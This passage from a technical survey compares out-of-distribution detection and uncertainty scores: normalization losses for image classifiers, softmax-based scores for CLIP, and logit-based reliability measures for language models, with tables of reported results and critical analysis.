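T2FNorm, the method of Regmi and colleagues, moves the division back one layer. During training it divides the feature vector by its length and by a temperature of 0.1, then passes the result to the last layer:

$$z = W\,\frac{h}{\tau\lVert h\rVert} + b.$$

The system also normalizes when it predicts a class, but when it computes the rejection score, it divides only by $\tau$, not by length. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the average feature length was 0.90 for familiar images and 0.15 for unfamiliar ones, a ratio of 6, compared with 2.8 for LogitNorm and 1.1 for ordinary training. Normalizing for this score too would make both kinds of vectors equally long, which is why detection got much worse when Regmi and colleagues tried it.

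The next table gives the FPR95 (the percentage of unfamiliar images accepted), averaged over three networks.

| Training data | Score | Ordinary | LogitNorm | T2FNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MSP | 51.9 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
| | Logsumexp | 34.5 | 55.3 | 20.1 |
| | DICE | 40.6 | 32.7 | 23.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | MSP | 79.4 | 67.6 | 65.1 |
| | Logsumexp | 75.0 | 68.5 | 63.0 |
| | DICE | 72.2 | 65.3 | 60.6 |

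T2FNorm barely improves on LogitNorm with MSP, but it also works with other scores. Regmi and colleagues attribute this to LogitNorm making the last layer's weights small and similar. The average positive weight was 0.03 with LogitNorm, 0.11 with ordinary training and 0.28 with T2FNorm. Small, similar weights let irrelevant features affect the logits and make it harder for DICE, which keeps only the largest contributions, to distinguish important contributions from the rest.

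The same measurements suggest another reason why logsumexp fails after LogitNorm. The weights averaged −0.003 with LogitNorm but 0.000 with the other two losses. Since the features can't be negative, a negative average weight lowers the mean logit more for images with longer feature vectors, which are mostly familiar. If a vector's length is spread evenly over its 512 features, this could lower the mean logit by up to 0.13 for a typical familiar image and 0.05 for an unfamiliar one. That 0.08 gap would cancel about half of the logsumexp difference calculated for LogitNorm in the previous section, which was about 0.15. Subtracting the mean logit before scoring would remove the effect.

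T2FNorm's accuracy ranged from 0.6 points below that of ordinary training to 0.2 points above it. Temperatures from 0.05 to 1 all worked reasonably well, so T2FNorm is easier to tune than LogitNorm. Regmi and colleagues tested only CIFAR-sized images and warn that the results may not hold at higher resolutions.

Partial normalization at scoring time may help. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tests a score based on curvature with respect to the features. On ImageNet-200, fully normalizing the features made the curvature of familiar and unfamiliar images almost identical, but partially normalizing them separated the two groups better than no normalization. The benefit may not carry over to MSP or MaxLogit, since they are different scores.

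### The neural-collapse argument

Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2023), in *Exploring Simple, High Quality Out-of-Distribution Detection with L2 Normalization*, independently developed almost the same method. They divide the features by their length during training, without a temperature, and use the original length as the score. Their argument starts from neural collapse. For a given limit on feature length, cross-entropy reaches its minimum only if all the training features are equally long. They suggest that a network achieves this by learning to produce features of similar length for any input, which makes length useless for detection. Normalizing during training makes all the features equally long before they reach the last layer, so the network no longer has to learn to equalize their lengths.

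They compared average feature lengths for CIFAR-10 photographs, house numbers, random noise and photographs with scrambled pixels. The four averages were nearly the same after ordinary training, but with normalization the CIFAR-10 average was much larger than the others. The table shows the AUROC of feature length for networks trained on CIFAR-10, before and after adding normalization.

| Network | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Accuracy |
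|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 82.4 → 95.8 | 84.4 → 88.4 | 86.4 → 89.9 | 92.4 → 92.0 |
| ResNet-18 | 77.8 → 97.4 | 81.0 → 88.7 | 80.5 → 91.1 | 93.7 → 92.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 85.8 → 98.6 | 77.7 → 90.4 | 77.8 → 91.9 | 93.8 → 94.1 |

The ordinary networks were trained for 350 passes and the normalized ones for only 60 or 100. The shorter training doesn't explain the gain, because an ordinary ResNet-18 stopped after 60 passes did even worse on house numbers, at 65.6%. But the baseline is weak, because the table scores both kinds of network by feature length, and MSP or MaxLogit would give an ordinary network a higher AUROC. LogitNorm does better than this method on CIFAR-100 images (91.0% against 88.7% for a ResNet-18) and about the same on house numbers.

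After this training, MaxLogit works almost as well as feature length. Over 15 ResNet-18s, MaxLogit averaged 96.9% on house numbers and 88.8% on CIFAR-100, compared with 97.4% and 88.7% for feature length. MSP is riskier because the unnormalized features are so long that many probabilities round to 1. To use MSP, Haas and colleagues first had to shrink the features by a factor they tuned on test data.

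Those long vectors also cast doubt on Regmi and colleagues' explanation of T2FNorm, that the network learns to give familiar images a feature length close to 1. When Haas and colleagues grouped their training images by feature length, the top group started at 40. The loss ignores length in both methods, so nothing keeps familiar images at 1, and the 0.90 in T2FNorm probably depends on details such as weight decay. Both methods produce a large gap in length between familiar and unfamiliar images, which neither explanation fully accounts for. In Haas and colleagues' network, the features that changed most during training ended up longest. That would make sense if each update lengthens them slightly, but Haas and colleagues leave the exact cause to future work.

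### Which loss to use

Retraining a convolutional network on ImageNet-1K with any of these losses is hard to justify on detection performance alone. ReAct, which caps unusually large activations before computing the logsumexp, reaches 77.4% on near-OOD and 93.7% on far-OOD images with the ordinary ResNet-50. This is slightly better than ELogitNorm with MSP and requires no retraining. ASH, which removes small activations and rescales the rest, reaches 78.2% and 95.7%. Scores like these can fail badly on other architectures, so they need testing on the network in use.

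If retraining is possible, better data augmentation may help more than a new loss. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with AugMix, which blends several altered copies of each training image. With ASH as the score, the model reached 82.2% on near-OOD and 96.1% on far-OOD images, and its accuracy rose from 76.2% to 77.6%. Augmentation is also the safest option when most unfamiliar inputs will closely resemble the known classes, because both LogitNorm and ELogitNorm tend to do worse on such inputs.

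The new losses make most sense for a network trained from scratch on small images with few classes, or one that will mainly receive far-OOD inputs. In those cases, T2FNorm is my first choice for logit scores, including MaxLogit, though Regmi and colleagues didn't test MaxLogit.

The evidence for ELogitNorm is stronger for nearest-neighbor distances and for ImageNet-sized images, on which these studies report no T2FNorm results. Plain LogitNorm is reasonable if the system will only use MSP and a suitable temperature is already known.

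None of these studies trained a vision transformer with its loss. Many transformers already normalize their final features, which leaves less variation in feature length for the losses to use. For transformers, ordinary training with a distance score is therefore the sounder starting point.

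## Scores from image-text and language models

CLIP, an image-text model that OpenAI released in 2021, divides every feature vector by its length before comparing it with others, so a rejection score for CLIP has to work without feature length. Its image and text networks learned from 400 million captioned pictures to give each picture and its caption vectors that point in similar directions. CLIP can sort photographs into new classes without being trained on those classes. A user writes one sentence per class, such as "this is a photo of a beagle", and CLIP picks the class whose sentence vector has the largest cosine with the image vector.

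### Maximum concept matching

Let $v$ be the image vector and $t_k$ the text vector of class $k$, both of length 1, so that their cosine is $s_k = v \cdot t_k$. Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, apply softmax to these cosines and use the largest probability as the score. They call it *maximum concept matching* (MCM):

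$$\text{MCM} = \max_k \frac{e^{s_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}.$$

This is the MSP with cosines in place of logits, and the temperature $\tau$ is 1 in most of the experiments. The obvious alternative is the largest cosine itself, which is CLIP's version of MaxLogit. The table gives the FPR95 averaged over four collections of unfamiliar images. For CLIP, FPR95 always means the percentage of unfamiliar images accepted.

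| Known classes | Largest cosine | MCM |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford-Cars | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Oxford-Pet | 0.14 | 1.70 |
| Food-101 | 2.37 | 1.86 |
| ImageNet, 10 classes | 2.22 | 0.33 |
| ImageNet, 20 classes | 13.93 | 2.60 |
| ImageNet-1K | 69.08 | 42.74 |

On ImageNet-1K, softmax also raises the AUROC from 83.6% to 90.8%. This reverses the usual result for ordinary convolutional classifiers, where MaxLogit tends to beat MSP on images of this kind. The image features aren't responsible for the reversal, because when Ming and colleagues trained an ordinary last layer on the same image network with cross-entropy, logsumexp accepted 35.9% of unfamiliar images and MSP accepted 59.9%.

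### Why the ranking reverses

Ming and colleagues argue that softmax sharpens the differences between cosines, which otherwise lie close together. But softmax can hardly do this at a temperature of 1. In their test with 100 ImageNet classes, the threshold on the MCM score was about 0.011, just above the 0.01 that each class would get if the probabilities were equal. Raising the temperature to 10 flattens the probabilities further, yet the results stayed about the same.

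De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, give a better explanation. If the temperature is large compared with the spread of the cosines, then for $K$ classes

$$\text{MCM} \approx \frac{1}{K} + \frac{1}{K\tau}\left(\max_k s_k - \bar s\right),$$

where $\bar s$ is the mean cosine. MCM therefore ranks images by how far the largest cosine exceeds the mean. Using that difference directly changed the FPR95 by less than 0.2 points on their core benchmarks.

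Softmax helps here because it subtracts the mean. In an ordinary classifier the mean logit usually stays near zero, so subtracting it changes little. CLIP's class vectors come from nearly identical sentences, and their average need not be zero, so the mean cosine can shift from one image to the next. On ImageNet this shift seems to be mostly noise.

The temperature also determines what happens with look-alike classes. This made-up example has 100 classes.

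| Image | Largest cosines | All other cosines | MCM, $\tau = 1$ | MCM, $\tau = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, clear | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.01126 | 0.999 |
| Familiar, two similar breeds | 0.27, 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.01125 | 0.50 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.01082 | 0.97 |

The largest cosine ranks the unfamiliar image first, but MCM at a temperature of 1 ranks it last. At that temperature, the second breed barely lowers the ambiguous dog's score. At 0.01, the two breeds split the probability, a known weakness of MSP. The temperature is worth checking when computing MCM from CLIP's ordinary class probabilities, because CLIP classifies with a low one (its training starts at 0.07).

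Ming and colleagues also prove that softmax can't increase the FPR95 if the temperature exceeds a certain bound, which they estimate at 0.65 for one test. But the bound is very sensitive to the MCM threshold, which they round to 0.011. An unrounded threshold of 0.0106 would put the bound at 1.05, above the temperature they used. The condition fails for Oxford-Pet, where softmax increased the FPR95.

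### Newer results for image-text models

MCM's advantage is much smaller when the unfamiliar images are hard to detect. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* tests CLIP with ImageNet-1K on three collections of such images. MCM averages an AUROC of 77.2%, against 77.0% for the largest cosine, but its FPR95 is slightly worse (78.8% against 77.5%). The paper's own score, LogitGap, subtracts the mean of the next-largest cosines from the largest and reaches an AUROC of 79.2% and an FPR95 of 75.2%.

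If LogitGap used every class, it would rank images exactly by the largest cosine minus the mean, as MCM nearly does. The gain must therefore come from using only the top 20% of classes, which leaves out classes unrelated to the image. Some of the reported gains may also reflect a weak baseline. With 20 ImageNet classes as familiar and 10 similar ones as unfamiliar, the LogitGap paper lists an FPR95 of 22.6% for MCM and 14.0% for LogitGap, but Ming and colleagues measured 12.9% for MCM on the same pair.

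De la Jara and colleagues tested seven scores on 17 sets of known classes, and every score had an FPR95 above 80% on at least one set. The largest cosine did well on birds, pets, food and satellite images, and MCM on ImageNet. With 200 bird species as the known classes, MCM accepted about 23% of unfamiliar images and the largest cosine about 2%.

A likely reason is that a list of 200 bird names has a high mean cosine with any photograph of a bird and a low one with a photograph of a kitchen. The mean is then strong evidence of whether the image shows a bird, but MCM discards it. With a thousand assorted classes, the mean is much less informative. The number of classes also matters by itself. When the researchers drew random subsets of ImageNet's classes, the largest cosine fell further behind MCM as the subsets grew.

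One remedy combines the original score with two others, one based on the largest cosine and one based on how far that cosine exceeds the mean. It converts each score into a percentile among familiar images and uses the lowest of the three. This method requires some unlabeled familiar images, and it lowered MCM's average FPR95 from 42.6% to 30.5%. Adding thousands of unrelated nouns as extra classes is riskier. One such method improved on MCM by 13.1 points on ImageNet but was 38.4 points worse on handwritten digits.

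Training a network on top of CLIP can change the choice of score again. *ALOOD* (2026) aligns the features of a laser-scan detector with CLIP's text vectors. It finds the largest cosine insufficient and multiplies it by the feature norm, so the score depends on feature length again. *Beyond Raw Similarity* (2026) fine-tunes CLIP and then uses logsumexp as the score.

### Ignorance or several good answers

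Each time a language model produces a *token* (a word or piece of a word), it applies softmax over a vocabulary of tens of thousands. Most work on language-model scores tries to catch wrong answers, so the AUROCs below measure how well a score separates correct answers from wrong ones. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how modern models normalize the final hidden state before computing the logits. The state's original length therefore has no effect on the logits, much as in CLIP.

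Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits*, asked LLaMA-2 to name a president. The most likely first name had a probability of only 0.377, because the model had learned about many presidents and split the probability among them. Asked about the future of the universe, it gave a much higher probability to the one hypothesis it had learned. A low top probability can mean that the model lacks the relevant knowledge or that it has several good continuations, just as an image classifier splits probability between two breeds of dog.

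LogTokU tries to tell these cases apart using raw logits. It treats each logit as an amount of evidence collected in training, using a *Dirichlet distribution*, a probability distribution over probability vectors.

1. At each token, take the $K$ largest logits and call them $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_K$, with sum $\alpha_0$.
2. Measure how evenly the evidence is divided:

$$\text{AU} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_0}\big(\psi(\alpha_k+1) - \psi(\alpha_0+1)\big).$$

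Here $\psi$ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm.

3. Measure how little evidence there is in total:

$$\text{EU} = \frac{K}{\sum_k (\alpha_k + 1)}.$$

4. Set the token's reliability to $1/(\text{AU} \times \text{EU})$, which is lowest when the evidence is both scarce and evenly divided.
5. Average the reliability of the least reliable tokens (25 in the best setting) to score the whole answer.

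Ma and colleagues illustrate the lost information with two pairs of logits that have the same softmax probabilities. Applying their formulas with $K = 2$ gives the following.

| Logits | Probabilities | AU | EU | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 18 | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.679 | 0.050 | 29.5 |
| 30, 28 | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.684 | 0.033 | 43.9 |

The second token is rated about one and a half times as reliable only because its logits are 10 higher. AU is close to its maximum of 0.693 in both rows, although the model prefers the candidate with the higher logit by more than seven to one. The formula treats logits of 20 and 18 as vote counts, whereas softmax exponentiates them first.

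### Is the level of the logits really evidence?

Cross-entropy doesn't change when the same constant is added to every logit, so it isn't obvious why a higher overall level should mean more knowledge. Ma and colleagues rewrite the loss as a sum in which one part penalizes large logits, but adding 10 to every logit still leaves the sum unchanged. They also prove that a training step on the logits never lowers the sum of the top $K$ logits if the correct token is among them. By the same calculation, the sum of the remaining logits falls by the same amount as the top $K$ sum rises. Training raises the leading logits relative to the rest, and a full set of probabilities preserves that difference.

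The experiments are more encouraging than the theory. Ma and colleagues tested six LLaMA models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They labeled the answers once by automatically measuring similarity to a reference answer and once by asking another language model. *Semantic entropy*, one of the baselines, samples several answers, groups them by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups. The table gives the AUROC in percent, averaged over the six models.

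| Score | Labels from text similarity | Labels from a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 64.8 | 56.1 |
| Token entropy | 67.5 | 58.2 |
| Semantic entropy | 54.4 | 56.9 |
| LogTokU | 73.0 | 61.0 |

LogTokU is ahead with both sets of labels, but its lead over plain entropy shrinks from more than five points to less than three with the second set, which is probably better. The lead also depends on averaging only the worst tokens. On the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, averaging all tokens reduces the lead over entropy to 0.3 points.

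A second experiment used EU alone to decide when a model should offer a second emotion label for a tweet. EU beat both probability and entropy on all six models. However, as described, one of these baselines adds a label when the model is confident and the other adds one when it is unsure, so they can't both be sensible comparisons.

*Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses logits to score sampled answers. Semantic entropy is zero whenever all the samples agree, even if they repeat the same mistake, and in some datasets nearly half of unanimous answers are wrong. Semantic energy takes the negative logit of each chosen token, averages it over the answer, adds up the averages for all answers with the same meaning and divides by the number of samples. A lower value indicates a more reliable answer.

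| Model | Questions | Semantic entropy | Semantic energy | Semantic energy, unanimous answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Chinese SimpleQA | 71.6 | 76.1 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | TriviaQA | 69.6 | 74.8 | 62.1 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B | Chinese SimpleQA | 77.4 | 80.2 | 58.9 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B | TriviaQA | 75.1 | 81.0 | 65.8 |

Semantic entropy gives the same score to every question with unanimous answers, so its AUROC on those questions is exactly 50%. Almost any informative number would break those ties, including the average token log-probability, which the paper doesn't test. The gains therefore don't show that raw logits are better than probabilities.

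The formula also depends on the logits being positive. Suppose four of five sampled answers agree and every chosen token has a logit of 20. The uncertainty is −16 for the common answer and −4 for the other, which correctly ranks the common answer as more reliable. Subtracting 30 from all the logits would leave the model's behavior unchanged but change the uncertainties to 8 and 2, making the other answer look more reliable. Ma, Pan and colleagues concede that cross-entropy doesn't fix the scale of the logits, and attribute whatever meaning the scale has to initialization and regularization.

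Subtracting the mean logit over the whole vocabulary at every token and recomputing the scores would settle much of this. If the AUROC stays the same, the evidence was already in the probabilities. *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly* (2026), which tracks changes in a model's predictions from token to token, subtracts the mean for this reason.

### Later tests

Liang and colleagues come closest to measuring how much softmax discards. They trained small classifiers to predict whether an answer was correct from sampled answers and token probabilities, then added features of the hidden state. The hidden state determines the logits, so it contains their common level along with much other information.

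| Model | TriviaQA | PopQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 89.3 → 89.7 | 90.6 → 91.2 | 80.0 → 79.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 88.4 → 90.8 | 92.9 → 96.5 | 80.3 → 80.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 89.4 → 89.9 | 89.9 → 90.7 | 77.3 → 77.4 |

Given these AUROCs, the logit level can add little, except in the instruction-tuned Qwen model. A different classifier might extract more. On open-ended questions, the hidden state helped most with confident mistakes. The difference between the two Qwen models also suggests that fine-tuning can change where the evidence is found, so a rule that works on a base model needs to be tested again afterward.

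Scores based on probabilities have done well without repeated sampling. *The First Token Knows* (2026) reports that confidence in the first token alone did at least as well as agreement among sampled answers in all six comparisons. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) compared a token margin with semantic entropy on TriviaQA. On Llama-3.2-3B, the token margin had an AUROC of 71.8% and semantic entropy had 69.1%. On Qwen2.5-3B, the figures were 88.7% and 89.2%. With only 200 questions per model, these differences are well within sampling error.

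### What a few log-probabilities can recover

Most commercial models don't provide raw logits. *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (2026) trains an open model to imitate such a model and uses the imitator's logits instead. That may give a useful score, but the level of those logits depends on how the imitator was trained. Ma, Chen and colleagues warn that LogTokU fails on models trained to copy another model's probabilities, because this training doesn't necessarily preserve the strength of the evidence.

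Even with full access, a threshold on raw logits doesn't carry over from one language model to another. The same is true of image classifiers.

According to *Certain but not Probable?* (2025), OpenAI and DeepSeek are among the services that return log-probabilities for the most likely tokens. If the service hasn't rescaled them with a temperature, subtracting two log-probabilities gives the exact gap between those tokens' logits. The user can also compute the top probability, its margin over the runner-up, and the total probability $r$ of the tokens not returned.

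Entropy is only partly recoverable. *Entropy Sentinel* (2026) cuts the sum off after 20 tokens, while *Certain but not Probable?* treats the missing probability as one extra token and calls the result a slight underestimate. How slight depends on $r$. If $H_0$ is the entropy computed with the extra token, $p_{\min}$ the smallest probability returned, $V$ the vocabulary size and $n$ the number of tokens returned, the true entropy lies between

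$$H_0 + r\max\!\left(0, \log\frac{r}{p_{\min}}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad H_0 + r\log(V-n).$$

Suppose a service returns probabilities of 0.40, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05 from a vocabulary of 50,000. The missing probability is 0.20 and $H_0$ is 1.54, but the true entropy could be anywhere from 1.82 to 3.70. If only 0.01 is missing, the true entropy is at most 0.11 above $H_0$.

If a service returns log-probabilities for only part of the vocabulary, a user can't recover the maximum logit or the logsumexp. The user also can't calculate the top logit's lead over the mean, which requires the log-probabilities of the entire vocabulary. Nor can the user compute LogTokU or semantic energy, or distinguish logits of (20, 18) from (30, 28).

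The returned tokens can still help to distinguish uncertainty about a fact from a choice among several acceptable answers. If the top five continuations are all names of presidents, a low top probability is no reason to reject the answer. If they are five different birth years for the same person, at most one is right, and the system should decline to answer or look the fact up.
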